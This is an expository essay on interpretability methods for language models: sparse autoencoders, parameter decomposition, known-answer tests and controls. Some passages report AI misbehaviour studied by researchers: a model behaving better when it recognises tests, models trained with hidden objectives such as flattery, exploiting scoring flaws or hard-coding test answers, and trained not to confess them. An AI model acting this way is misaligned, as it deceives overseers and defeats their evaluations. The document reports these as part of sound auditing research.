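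The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The SAE detectors did the same with the strengths of a few dictionary items. The researchers expected these detectors to work better on new kinds of prompt, because using only a few meaningful items would leave less room to fit accidental patterns in the training examples.

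They found the opposite. They measured each detector by the chance that it gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. The best single dictionary item could not even fit the training examples. With about 20 items, the SAE detectors did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

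In another test, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the real activations. The probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones, so the reconstruction had apparently lost some of the information that mattered.

The SAE did help the researchers find a fault in their data. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too.

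One task is weak evidence about a general method, but other groups also had disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE detectors with simple baselines on many datasets, and the SAEs rarely did better. Simple methods could also find faults in datasets. The same researchers write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results "initially tricked" them, and that the gains disappeared once they looked hard for a good baseline. An Anthropic team, however, found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

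Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE or the model caused the poor results. The SAE might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would have performed poorly. Or "harmful intent" might be a vague category that depends on who labelled the prompts, although it would then be surprising that the linear probe did so well on new prompts. They guessed that several of these explanations were true at once.

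### Faults in the dictionaries

Some known faults of SAEs, such as feature absorption, follow from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model uses one pattern for animals and adds a second, at right angles to it, for dogs. A text about a dog then needs two dictionary items, with a penalty of 2λ. If the SAE merges the two patterns into a single "dog" item, the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The "animal" item then does not activate when the animal is a dog, so a researcher who relied on it to detect animals would miss every dog.

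Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad item with several narrow ones, such as separate items for dogs in stories and dogs in veterinary advice. At the extreme, the dictionary could have one item for every text in the training data, which would make each description very short but reveal nothing general about the model. A small dictionary avoids some splitting but leaves features out. Researchers have found that the items in large dictionaries can often be divided further, so no dictionary size seems right.

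Changing the penalty can introduce new faults. Some SAEs penalise the number of active items instead of their total strength. Smith and colleagues found that this limits only the average number of active items, so a few items can be active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these often make no sense. Adding a penalty for such items removed most of them and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

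Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though the SAEs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs with versions partly fixed at random values, using activations from real models. The random versions scored almost as well for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better for making targeted changes (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these measures therefore do not show that an SAE has found the model's own features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly concludes that SAEs can behave well without finding the same features each time.

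SAEs have been more useful when researchers did not know what they were looking for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and others on the DeepMind team, credits them with helping to show that language models sometimes plan ahead and that they represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. SAEs also helped researchers discover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team thinks that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to collect examples of it and train a probe.

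The question-mark episode shows how the two methods can be combined. Researchers found a possible problem with the SAE, checked the data, and then used a probe for detection. This fits Kästner and Crook's advice to coordinate several discovery strategies better than it fits the hope that one method would make a whole model readable.

### Sharkey's explanation: the wrong concepts

Lee Sharkey, who helped introduce SAEs to the study of language models, thinks the problem is the concepts behind them. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), he uses Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers share a set of assumptions until unsolved puzzles build up into a crisis. Sharkey describes a first wave of interpretability research, from about 2012 to 2021, in which researchers looked for meaning in single neurons but struggled with polysemantic ones. A second wave began in 2022 with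 superposition and SAEs. He thinks this wave had reached its own crisis by 2025, and that the DeepMind results were the final problem that brought it on.

On his account, the field took nearly all its ideas from computational neuroscience. Researchers in both fields look for the inputs that most excite a neuron and disable parts to see what changes. Neuroscientists described neurons with mixed roles and used methods much like SAEs well before interpretability researchers did. Jonas and Kording had learned little about the 6502 chip from similar tuning and lesion studies, so there was some reason to worry about borrowing from neuroscience.

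Sharkey's main complaint is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Olah had admitted that features were surprisingly hard to define. If a feature is a property that people can name, the definition excludes anything people don't understand. If it is any function of the input, "a car or a cat" also counts as a feature.

Sharkey suggests starting with the weights. In parameter decomposition, researchers try to write all the network's weights θ as a sum of components,

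θ = θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub> + … + θ<sub>n</sub>

where each component carries out one job. They can then define a feature as whatever property of the input sets a particular component to work. Infinitely many sets of components add up to the same weights, so Sharkey sets three requirements:

- **Faithful.** The components must add up to the original weights.
- **Minimal.** The network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. A component that stores the fact that the sky is blue should be removable when the text has nothing to do with the sky.
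- **Simple.** Each component should contain as little machinery as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as one component.

In theory this should prevent features from going missing, because the sum must include all the weights. It should also limit splitting, because the components must add up to the same network, whereas an SAE's dictionary can grow indefinitely. So if Sharkey's explanation is right, a method based on mechanisms will avoid these faults and keep working as models get larger.

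Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, including Sharkey, tested the idea in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) on a language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They divided each table of weights into pieces that detect one pattern in the incoming activations and add another pattern to the output. They also made the requirements stricter by asking that the network still work with any combination of unneeded pieces removed. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they look unneeded, but removing only one makes the score wrong. During training, a program therefore searched for the combinations whose removal did the most damage.

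The method used about 10,000 pieces, and on average 205 of them mattered at any one token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same. Dictionary methods, by contrast, kept splitting features when given larger dictionaries. This is good evidence for one of Sharkey's predictions, at least in a small model.

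The decomposition was still far from exact. When random combinations of pieces that the method had marked as unneeded were partly or wholly removed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27 per cent of its training. A short search for damaging combinations found some that did moderate harm, but a longer search found some that made the output almost unrelated to the original's. Some of these pieces evidently mattered in combination.

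Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote one piece by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better, and the researchers had picked a behaviour that seemed easy to isolate. They nevertheless said in a forum post with the same title that the approach was more or less ready for models people care about. One reader doubted this, because the method looks for pieces that matter only occasionally, while the circuits behind something like deception might be active much of the time. The reply was that the method had already found pieces active on almost every token, and should have trouble only when many such circuits share a layer.

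Decomposing a model also takes a lot of computing. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced the amount by analysing only the inputs of interest and leaving everything else in one large component. They extracted the part of a small model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7 per cent of the computing that the full decomposition had needed.

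An outside test on larger models was less encouraging. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) compared the 2026 method with its own, which links each piece of the weights to a feature in the activations. It also tested a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but approximates a layer's calculation instead of just its activations. An AI judge was shown four texts on which a piece was active and one text from a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

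| Model | Parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Transcoder | Pieces tied to features (Cao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 54% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 29% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 60% | 57% |

On the two larger models, the judge did no better than chance at making sense of the original method's pieces. Removing those pieces from the weights affected a chosen feature no more precisely than removing random ones. Cao and colleagues were comparing a rival's method with their own, and they tested only one table of weights per model, so a better-tuned version might do better. But the result seriously weakens the claim that the method was ready for larger models.

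Their method also departs from Sharkey's proposal. They left out the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and survive removal in any combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. They also brought back activation features, which Sharkey wanted to treat as less basic than mechanisms. Their success supports his view that the older concepts were inadequate, but not the replacements he proposed.

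### Hendrycks and Hiscott's explanation: a system without neat concepts

In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott treat SAEs as the latest in a series of failures that includes pictures of what excites a neuron and maps of which parts of an image influenced a decision. They suggest that SAEs may have disappointed because some concepts are spread too widely across the network, or because the network does not use a neat set of human concepts. This would fit their view of AI models as complex systems.

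Korznikov and colleagues showed that most SAE designs miss over nine-tenths of the features even in data where the features certainly exist. We can therefore infer little about a language model from the failure of SAEs on it, as with the analyses that failed on the 6502.

The linear probe's success is also some evidence against the view that the model lacked a usable concept of harm. A weighted sum of activations detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in disguises that were absent from the probe's training data. The model's activations therefore contained the information in a fairly simple form, but the SAE failed to isolate it. This doesn't show that the model has a single concept of harm, because the probe may combine many smaller ones. The probe's success also reveals little about how the model calculated the information or what it uses it for.

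If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, explanations should get much longer as researchers test them more strictly. Bushnaq and colleagues found an example of this. Their model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". Six pieces of the weights seemed to explain why. Four carried the information that a princess is female, and two made a pronoun more likely after "lost". With only those six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

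The six-piece explanation failed when the researchers restored other pieces in the most damaging combination they could find, which reduced the word's probability to less than 0.0005. A more robust explanation needed 150 pieces, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. The six pieces were enough to produce the word, but not to suppress other parts of the model that promoted different words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many circuits in earlier research look simple for the same reason.

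Needing 150 parts to explain one word makes it hard to understand a whole model, but it less clearly shows resistance to explanation. The 150 are a small share of the 10,000 pieces, 95 of them also appeared when the researchers changed the princess to a prince, and nobody knows how strict the test should be. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a thorough enough search can sometimes make an explanation that most people would accept fail, by adding up tiny effects from parts unrelated to the task.

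### Nanda's explanation: the wrong goal

Neel Nanda leads the DeepMind interpretability team. By the time Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, he had given up hoping that researchers would fully reverse engineer AI models, but he thought partial understanding could still be very useful. The team set out its new approach that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

They think they went wrong in 2024 by judging SAEs on reconstruction error and sparsity. They could improve both numbers, but did not know how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They propose choosing a practical task that stands in for a larger goal, trying the simplest method first, and developing a more complicated one only if that fails. The task can be a test of understanding, such as finding a goal that someone else has hidden in a model.

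Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activation, then subtracted it to make the model less aware of being tested. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this crude method. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also uses this example to argue for simple methods and objective tasks. The team acknowledges that it can be hard to tell whether such a change has removed the awareness or disturbed the model in some other way.

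If the mistake was to seek complete explanations, we would expect researchers to keep solving practical problems with partial knowledge and simple tools, but not to find complete explanations. The linear probe and the Sonnet tests fit this prediction. They also fit Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice to work with broad patterns across many neurons, so they don't show which diagnosis is right.

Nanda's team is changing the question, and whether that is fair depends on what people wanted from the old one. The Sonnet experiment gave much of what they needed to companies that want to know whether their tests are reliable, but not to people who wanted to know how the model recognises tests. The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that once researchers judge their work by its results on tasks, work that produces understanding without an immediate gain will disappear.

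### Gao's defence of the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on networks with mostly zero weights, still thinks full understanding is worth pursuing. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares practical methods to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer may form a misleading picture. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and can reveal several false assumptions at once. He thinks full understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as when a model might be scheming.

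Gao also argues that understanding will last longer, because people who know why a fix works can judge whether it will work on a very different future model, while people who found it by trial and error cannot. One commenter on the essay added that if developers use a simple signal of bad behaviour to improve a model, they may train it to behave badly without producing the signal.

He disagrees that ambitious research lacks ways to measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with those that its written explanation predicts, and see whether the model gets worse. They can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which leaves plenty of room to improve. As a sign of progress, he notes that a well-known circuit from 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each,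 while his team's circuits explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits that the comparison is harder because his team had to train special networks to get these circuits.

Another commenter thought full understanding was unattainable, because a person who could answer any question about a model would have to take in all its detail. The commenter asked how Gao's goal would differ from the pragmatic one if he settled for rough but reliable answers. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and Nanda's team does not want all ambitious work to stop. They mostly disagree about whether researchers should have to show, in the meantime, that such work helps with practical tasks.

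### Which explanation later results favour

The comparison by Cao and colleagues is the most informative result so far, because the models stayed the same while the methods changed. On the same weights in Gemma-2-2B, the judge's success rose from 20 to 62 per cent, so at least part of the earlier failure came from the methods and the concepts behind them. But the test measures only whether the texts that activate one piece have something in common. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the trouble to arise in explaining what the model does from all the pieces together, which the test does not measure.

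Their view would gain support if explanations that pass strict tests kept growing as fast as the models, whatever pieces researchers used, and would lose support if a better decomposition could explain the princess example with only a dozen pieces.

The dispute between Nanda and Gao needs a different kind of evidence. If a detailed explanation of a circuit let someone fix a problem that probes and simple changes to activations could not, Nanda's own standard would favour more ambitious work. Gao's case would be weaker if the simple methods kept working in new models without anyone knowing why.

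## How to tell a poor method from an unexplainable system

A method's failure to explain a system is stronger evidence that the system is beyond understanding if the method rarely fails on systems that people can understand. For a researcher who starts at even odds, a failure raises the chance that the system is beyond understanding to about 91 per cent if the method fails on 10 per cent of understandable systems, but only to about 53 per cent if it fails on 90 per cent of them.

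Trying more methods may help less than it seems. Suppose ten methods each fail on 90 per cent of understandable systems. If their failures are independent, all ten fail on only about 35 per cent of those systems (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35). Ten failures then raise the chance that the system is beyond understanding to 74 per cent. But if all ten methods fail on the same systems, the chance stays at 53 per cent however many of them the researcher tries. Sharkey complains that interpretability researchers took nearly all their ideas from one field, which is a reason to expect their methods to fail on the same systems.

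Apparent success can mislead too. Suppose a method gives a convincing result on 90 per cent of understandable systems and on 87 per cent of systems with nothing to find. If a system is equally likely to be either kind, a convincing result raises the probability that it is understandable from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent. Researchers therefore need to know how often a method gives convincing results when there is nothing to find, as well as how often it succeeds on understandable systems.

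### Networks with known workings

A known-answer test tries a method on a system that people already understand, as Jonas and Kording did with the 6502 chip. To test methods for neural networks, researchers can build a network to a known design. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. One such program computes, at each letter, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For "xacx" it gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

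The compiled network has four layers. The second marks each x with a 1, the third averages the marks up to the current letter, and the first and last do nothing. A good method should identify the marking and the averaging, and should not attribute a function to the other two layers.

This network is much tidier than a trained one because the compiler gives every intermediate result its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues therefore also used training to compress compiled networks into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition.

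*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers that get their weights from training but still follow a known circuit. The training rewards a network for responding as the circuit would when someone swaps the activity of one component between two inputs. The circuit comes from a Tracr program in 85 of the networks, and in the last it is a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the right name. But each step of the known circuit occupies a whole attention head or layer, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

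Researchers can also plant something in a full-size language model. In 2025 a group at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. Four teams tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). People can attempt such a task only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent, which can start afresh each time, and built 56 models for it to investigate.

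Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Further training taught the models not to confess. In each run, the agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

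| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of many varied answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

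The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. SAEs helped little overall.

The results also depended heavily on how a model had been trained. The agent's success rate, averaged across all tools, was 51.3 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the milder training against confessing. It was 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, and on these no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A method's failure rate on one kind of model is therefore a poor guide to its failure rate on another.

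Some failures were the agent's fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE gave the agent a good clue by pointing to features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The SAE did help the agent discover a bias against AI regulation in one group's model. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, though three other tools raised this to 14 or 15. Someone who looked only at the final scores could not tell whether a tool had found nothing or the agent had failed to use its clues.

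A known-answer test also requires the answer to be in the system. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model after allowing for chance. Only seven passed, so a method that found nothing in the other six might have been right.

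### Whether built systems are too tidy

Critics can object that methods that work on built systems may fail on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues concede that compiled networks may not be realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to investigate, because narrow extra training can leave readable traces that ordinary training might not.

The objection weakens the evidence from a good score more than from a bad one. Tidy networks are usually easier to explain, so a method that fails on one will probably fail on a messier network too. Methods designed for messy networks are an exception. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), for example, separates overlapping patterns, so it may do badly on a compiled network where nothing overlaps and still work on a messier one.

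Researchers can address part of the objection by making the test harder in steps. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from 3,200 features. When all the features were equally common, the TopK design, which allows only a fixed number of active items at a time, recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the other three recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language models, TopK's score fell to 43 per cent, and every design found mainly the most common features. Comparing the two results is much more informative than a single score, because it shows that rare features are a weak point even for the best design.

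Lindsay prefers to test neuroscience methods on ordinary trained networks whose workings nobody knows. She thinks they are better suited to this than the 6502 because their units resemble neurons enough to meet the assumptions of many methods. She also sees an advantage in not knowing the answer, because people who know it may steer an analysis towards it without noticing, and because a hand-built system contains only the kinds of mechanism that somebody has already thought of.

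Lindsay would judge a method by its results, using four grades. The lowest is for results that nobody can interpret, and the second is for results that give some intuition but suggest no experiment. The third is for results that suggest a definite experiment, and the top grade is for those whose experiment confirms the idea. For example, a network might recognise handwritten digits in noisy images, and an analysis might separate its activity into patterns for the digit and patterns for the noise. If that account is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and report every result, including failures.

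By this standard, Gao and colleagues' account of how a network closes its brackets would earn the top grade, because it predicted mistakes that the network then made. The standard is less helpful when a method finds nothing, because if nobody knows how the network works, a low grade could be due to either the method or the network, which is the original problem. Built networks are better for measuring how often methods fail, and Lindsay's procedure is better for checking that a success is real.

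### Controls with nothing to find

Researchers can estimate how often a method gives false positives by applying it where there is nothing to find. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* mentions an example from 2009, in which Bennett and colleagues applied standard brain-imaging methods to a dead salmon and parts of its brain appeared to be active.

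In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar check on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a network's decision. When they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, which mostly traced the outlines of objects. Such a map cannot explain what the network learned, even if it looks sensible, because it hardly changes when the learned weights are removed.

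Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. An AI model wrote an explanation of when each dictionary item was active, then used it to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were words that activated the item. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the explanations for the random versions scored about as well as those for the trained ones.

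A network with random weights still responds in much the same way each time it receives the word "cat". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can therefore learn a feature that is active on "cat", and the explanation "active on the word cat" will score very well. That explanation is correct for the random network, but the regularity it describes comes from the text, not from training. So an equally good score on a trained network is no evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned.

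Heap and colleagues ran another control, which confirmed that the text matters. They gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that "cat" was represented differently each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing. They also found that the number of different words an item responded to did distinguish trained models from random ones. This number increased in later layers of trained models, while items in random models mostly responded to one or a few words.

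Some researchers thought people were making too much of the result. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one pointed out that single-word features are the easiest to explain, so a score that counts them equally with more abstract features will hide the difference. Another noted that an Anthropic team had tried SAEs on a random one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-word features, but could not make sense of most of the others. These replies are a stronger defence of SAEs than of the scores. Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs may well find learned features in trained models, and say only that a high average score does not prove that they have.

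In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and again found that SAEs on a random network could get high explanation scores. They also measured how stable the features were. They trained 96 SAEs on the same data from the trained network, changing only the random starting weights, and called a feature stable if at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs contained a close match. About half the features from the trained network were stable, but hardly any from the random network were. Stability therefore responds to training in a way that explanation scores do not, though the network could still make little use of a stable feature.

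Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and restricted the SAE, so their control answers a different question. Their best-scoring restricted version was not very random, because its patterns could turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting values during training. A pattern that began at right angles to a real feature could therefore end up with an overlap of 0.6. When they held the patterns fixed, one SAE accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary version. Fixed patterns also did worse at targeted changes, but they could be just as good at detecting a concept from a single item, probably because a few of more than 70,000 random patterns will match almost any concept by luck. The detection score is therefore the least trustworthy of these measures, and the overall result is a little less damaging to SAEs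 than it first appears.

The tests can also be faulty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined a widely used set of SAE tests by scoring the same SAE repeatedly, comparing scores with known answers on artificial examples, and checking whether the tests could distinguish stages of training. Two were so unreliable that he advises against using them, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. A small difference in scores between two SAEs, or between a trained network and a random one, may therefore not reflect a real difference.

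### When many explanations pass

A method can pass all these checks and still produce one of several explanations that fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

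Researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. When they read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, they found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

A single unit shows how this can happen. Suppose its activation is a + b, which is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit can be read as an OR gate if anything above 0.5 counts as "on", or as an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. The readings of all the units have to be consistent with each other, which rules out many combinations but evidently leaves plenty, even though Méloux and colleagues did not count readings that only swap 0 and 1.

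They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. A network can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", for example, or as "a without b, or b without a". They tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to locate one or the other. In each, swapping activity between inputs always had the effect the algorithm predicted.

The typical number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The same effect might reduce the number in language models, which do many things at once, but nobody can list all the explanations of a network that size. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten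 0s from 1s.

These numbers probably overstate the disagreement. Many of the 85 circuits are likely to be near copies of each other, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. Two quite different circuits can also both be real if the network has more than one way to compute XOR. They conflict only when someone presents each as the only way.

Better criteria could eliminate some candidate explanations. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts isn't enough, because several may tie, and one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for everything the network does internally and to justify whatever it leaves out. Suppose a network contains two complete XOR circuits and averages their outputs. Each circuit passes the usual test by itself. If the explanation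 must also predict the effect of damaging either circuit, only the one that includes both circuits and the averaging passes.

Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar criterion, requiring that a circuit still work when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed. The drawback is that their explanation of one word grew from six pieces to 150. Closer measurement can also help, as it did when researchers examined the inputs to each neuron in the modular addition networks. Nobody has shown that such criteria would leave exactly one explanation of a large network.

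Engineers may not need to choose between two explanations of a network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. If two explanations of a network also predict the same results for every input and every intervention, an engineer can use either. If their predictions differ for a case that nobody has tried, researchers can test that case next.

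Researchers see similar instability in larger models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how the circuit for a concept can change substantially when researchers swap examples for equivalent ones or paraphrase the prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. They concluded that people should treat an SAE's dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

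Gerasimov and colleagues studied the features that don't reappear. Most respond to superficial things such as punctuation or word fragments, and removing them barely changes the model's predictions. Different SAEs place these features in the same region of activation space but divide that region differently, much as one surveyor might map a field using north and east and another using north-east and north-west.

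Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same pattern in artificial data where individual features certainly existed, so the pattern alone does not show that the region has no such features or that researchers are wrong to look for them. They made 100 features and squeezed 20 of them into a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly and also found the plane, but divided it differently from one run to the next. A further analysis recovered some of the 20 by using examples in which only one of the unstable items was active, so in this case the SAEs were at fault.

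### What different patterns of results suggest

The method is probably at fault if it fails on a system whose workings are already known and that resembles the one researchers care about, or if another method succeeds on the same system. For example, SAEs that miss rare features in artificial data will probably miss them in language models too. If a method scores equally well on trained and random networks, either it has found nothing that training produced or the score can't detect what it found. Researchers can use another measure to tell which is true, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with stability.

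Concluding that a system is unexplainable takes more evidence. A method would first have to succeed on most systems of similar size and messiness whose answers are already known, which no current method has done. Several methods with different assumptions would then have to fail on the new system. The best tool in AuditBench failed in 42 per cent of runs. If it failed that often on understandable systems in general, someone who started at even odds that a system is beyond understanding should move to about 70 per cent after a failure. At 78 per cent, the average failure rate on the hardest models, they should move only to 56 per cent. Even these figures overstate what a failure would show, because finding one planted behaviour is much easier than explaining how a model works.

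Comparisons between systems can still show that the way a system is built affects how hard it is to explain with particular methods. In AuditBench, the average success rate fell by more than half when the training changed but the tools and hidden behaviours stayed the same. Gao and colleagues' comparison of sparse and ordinary networks also shows this effect. Neither comparison shows that the harder system has no explanation.

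Researchers should suspect that a question has no single answer when competing explanations make the same predictions about every test anyone can think of, or when a broader question gets a stable answer and the narrower one doesn't. In the second case, they can build a system as much like the real one as possible in which the narrower question definitely has an answer. If the method finds that answer but keeps giving different answers on the real system, the question probably has no single answer there. If the method fails on both, as the SAEs did with the 20 features in a plane, researchers need a better method before they can conclude anything about the question.
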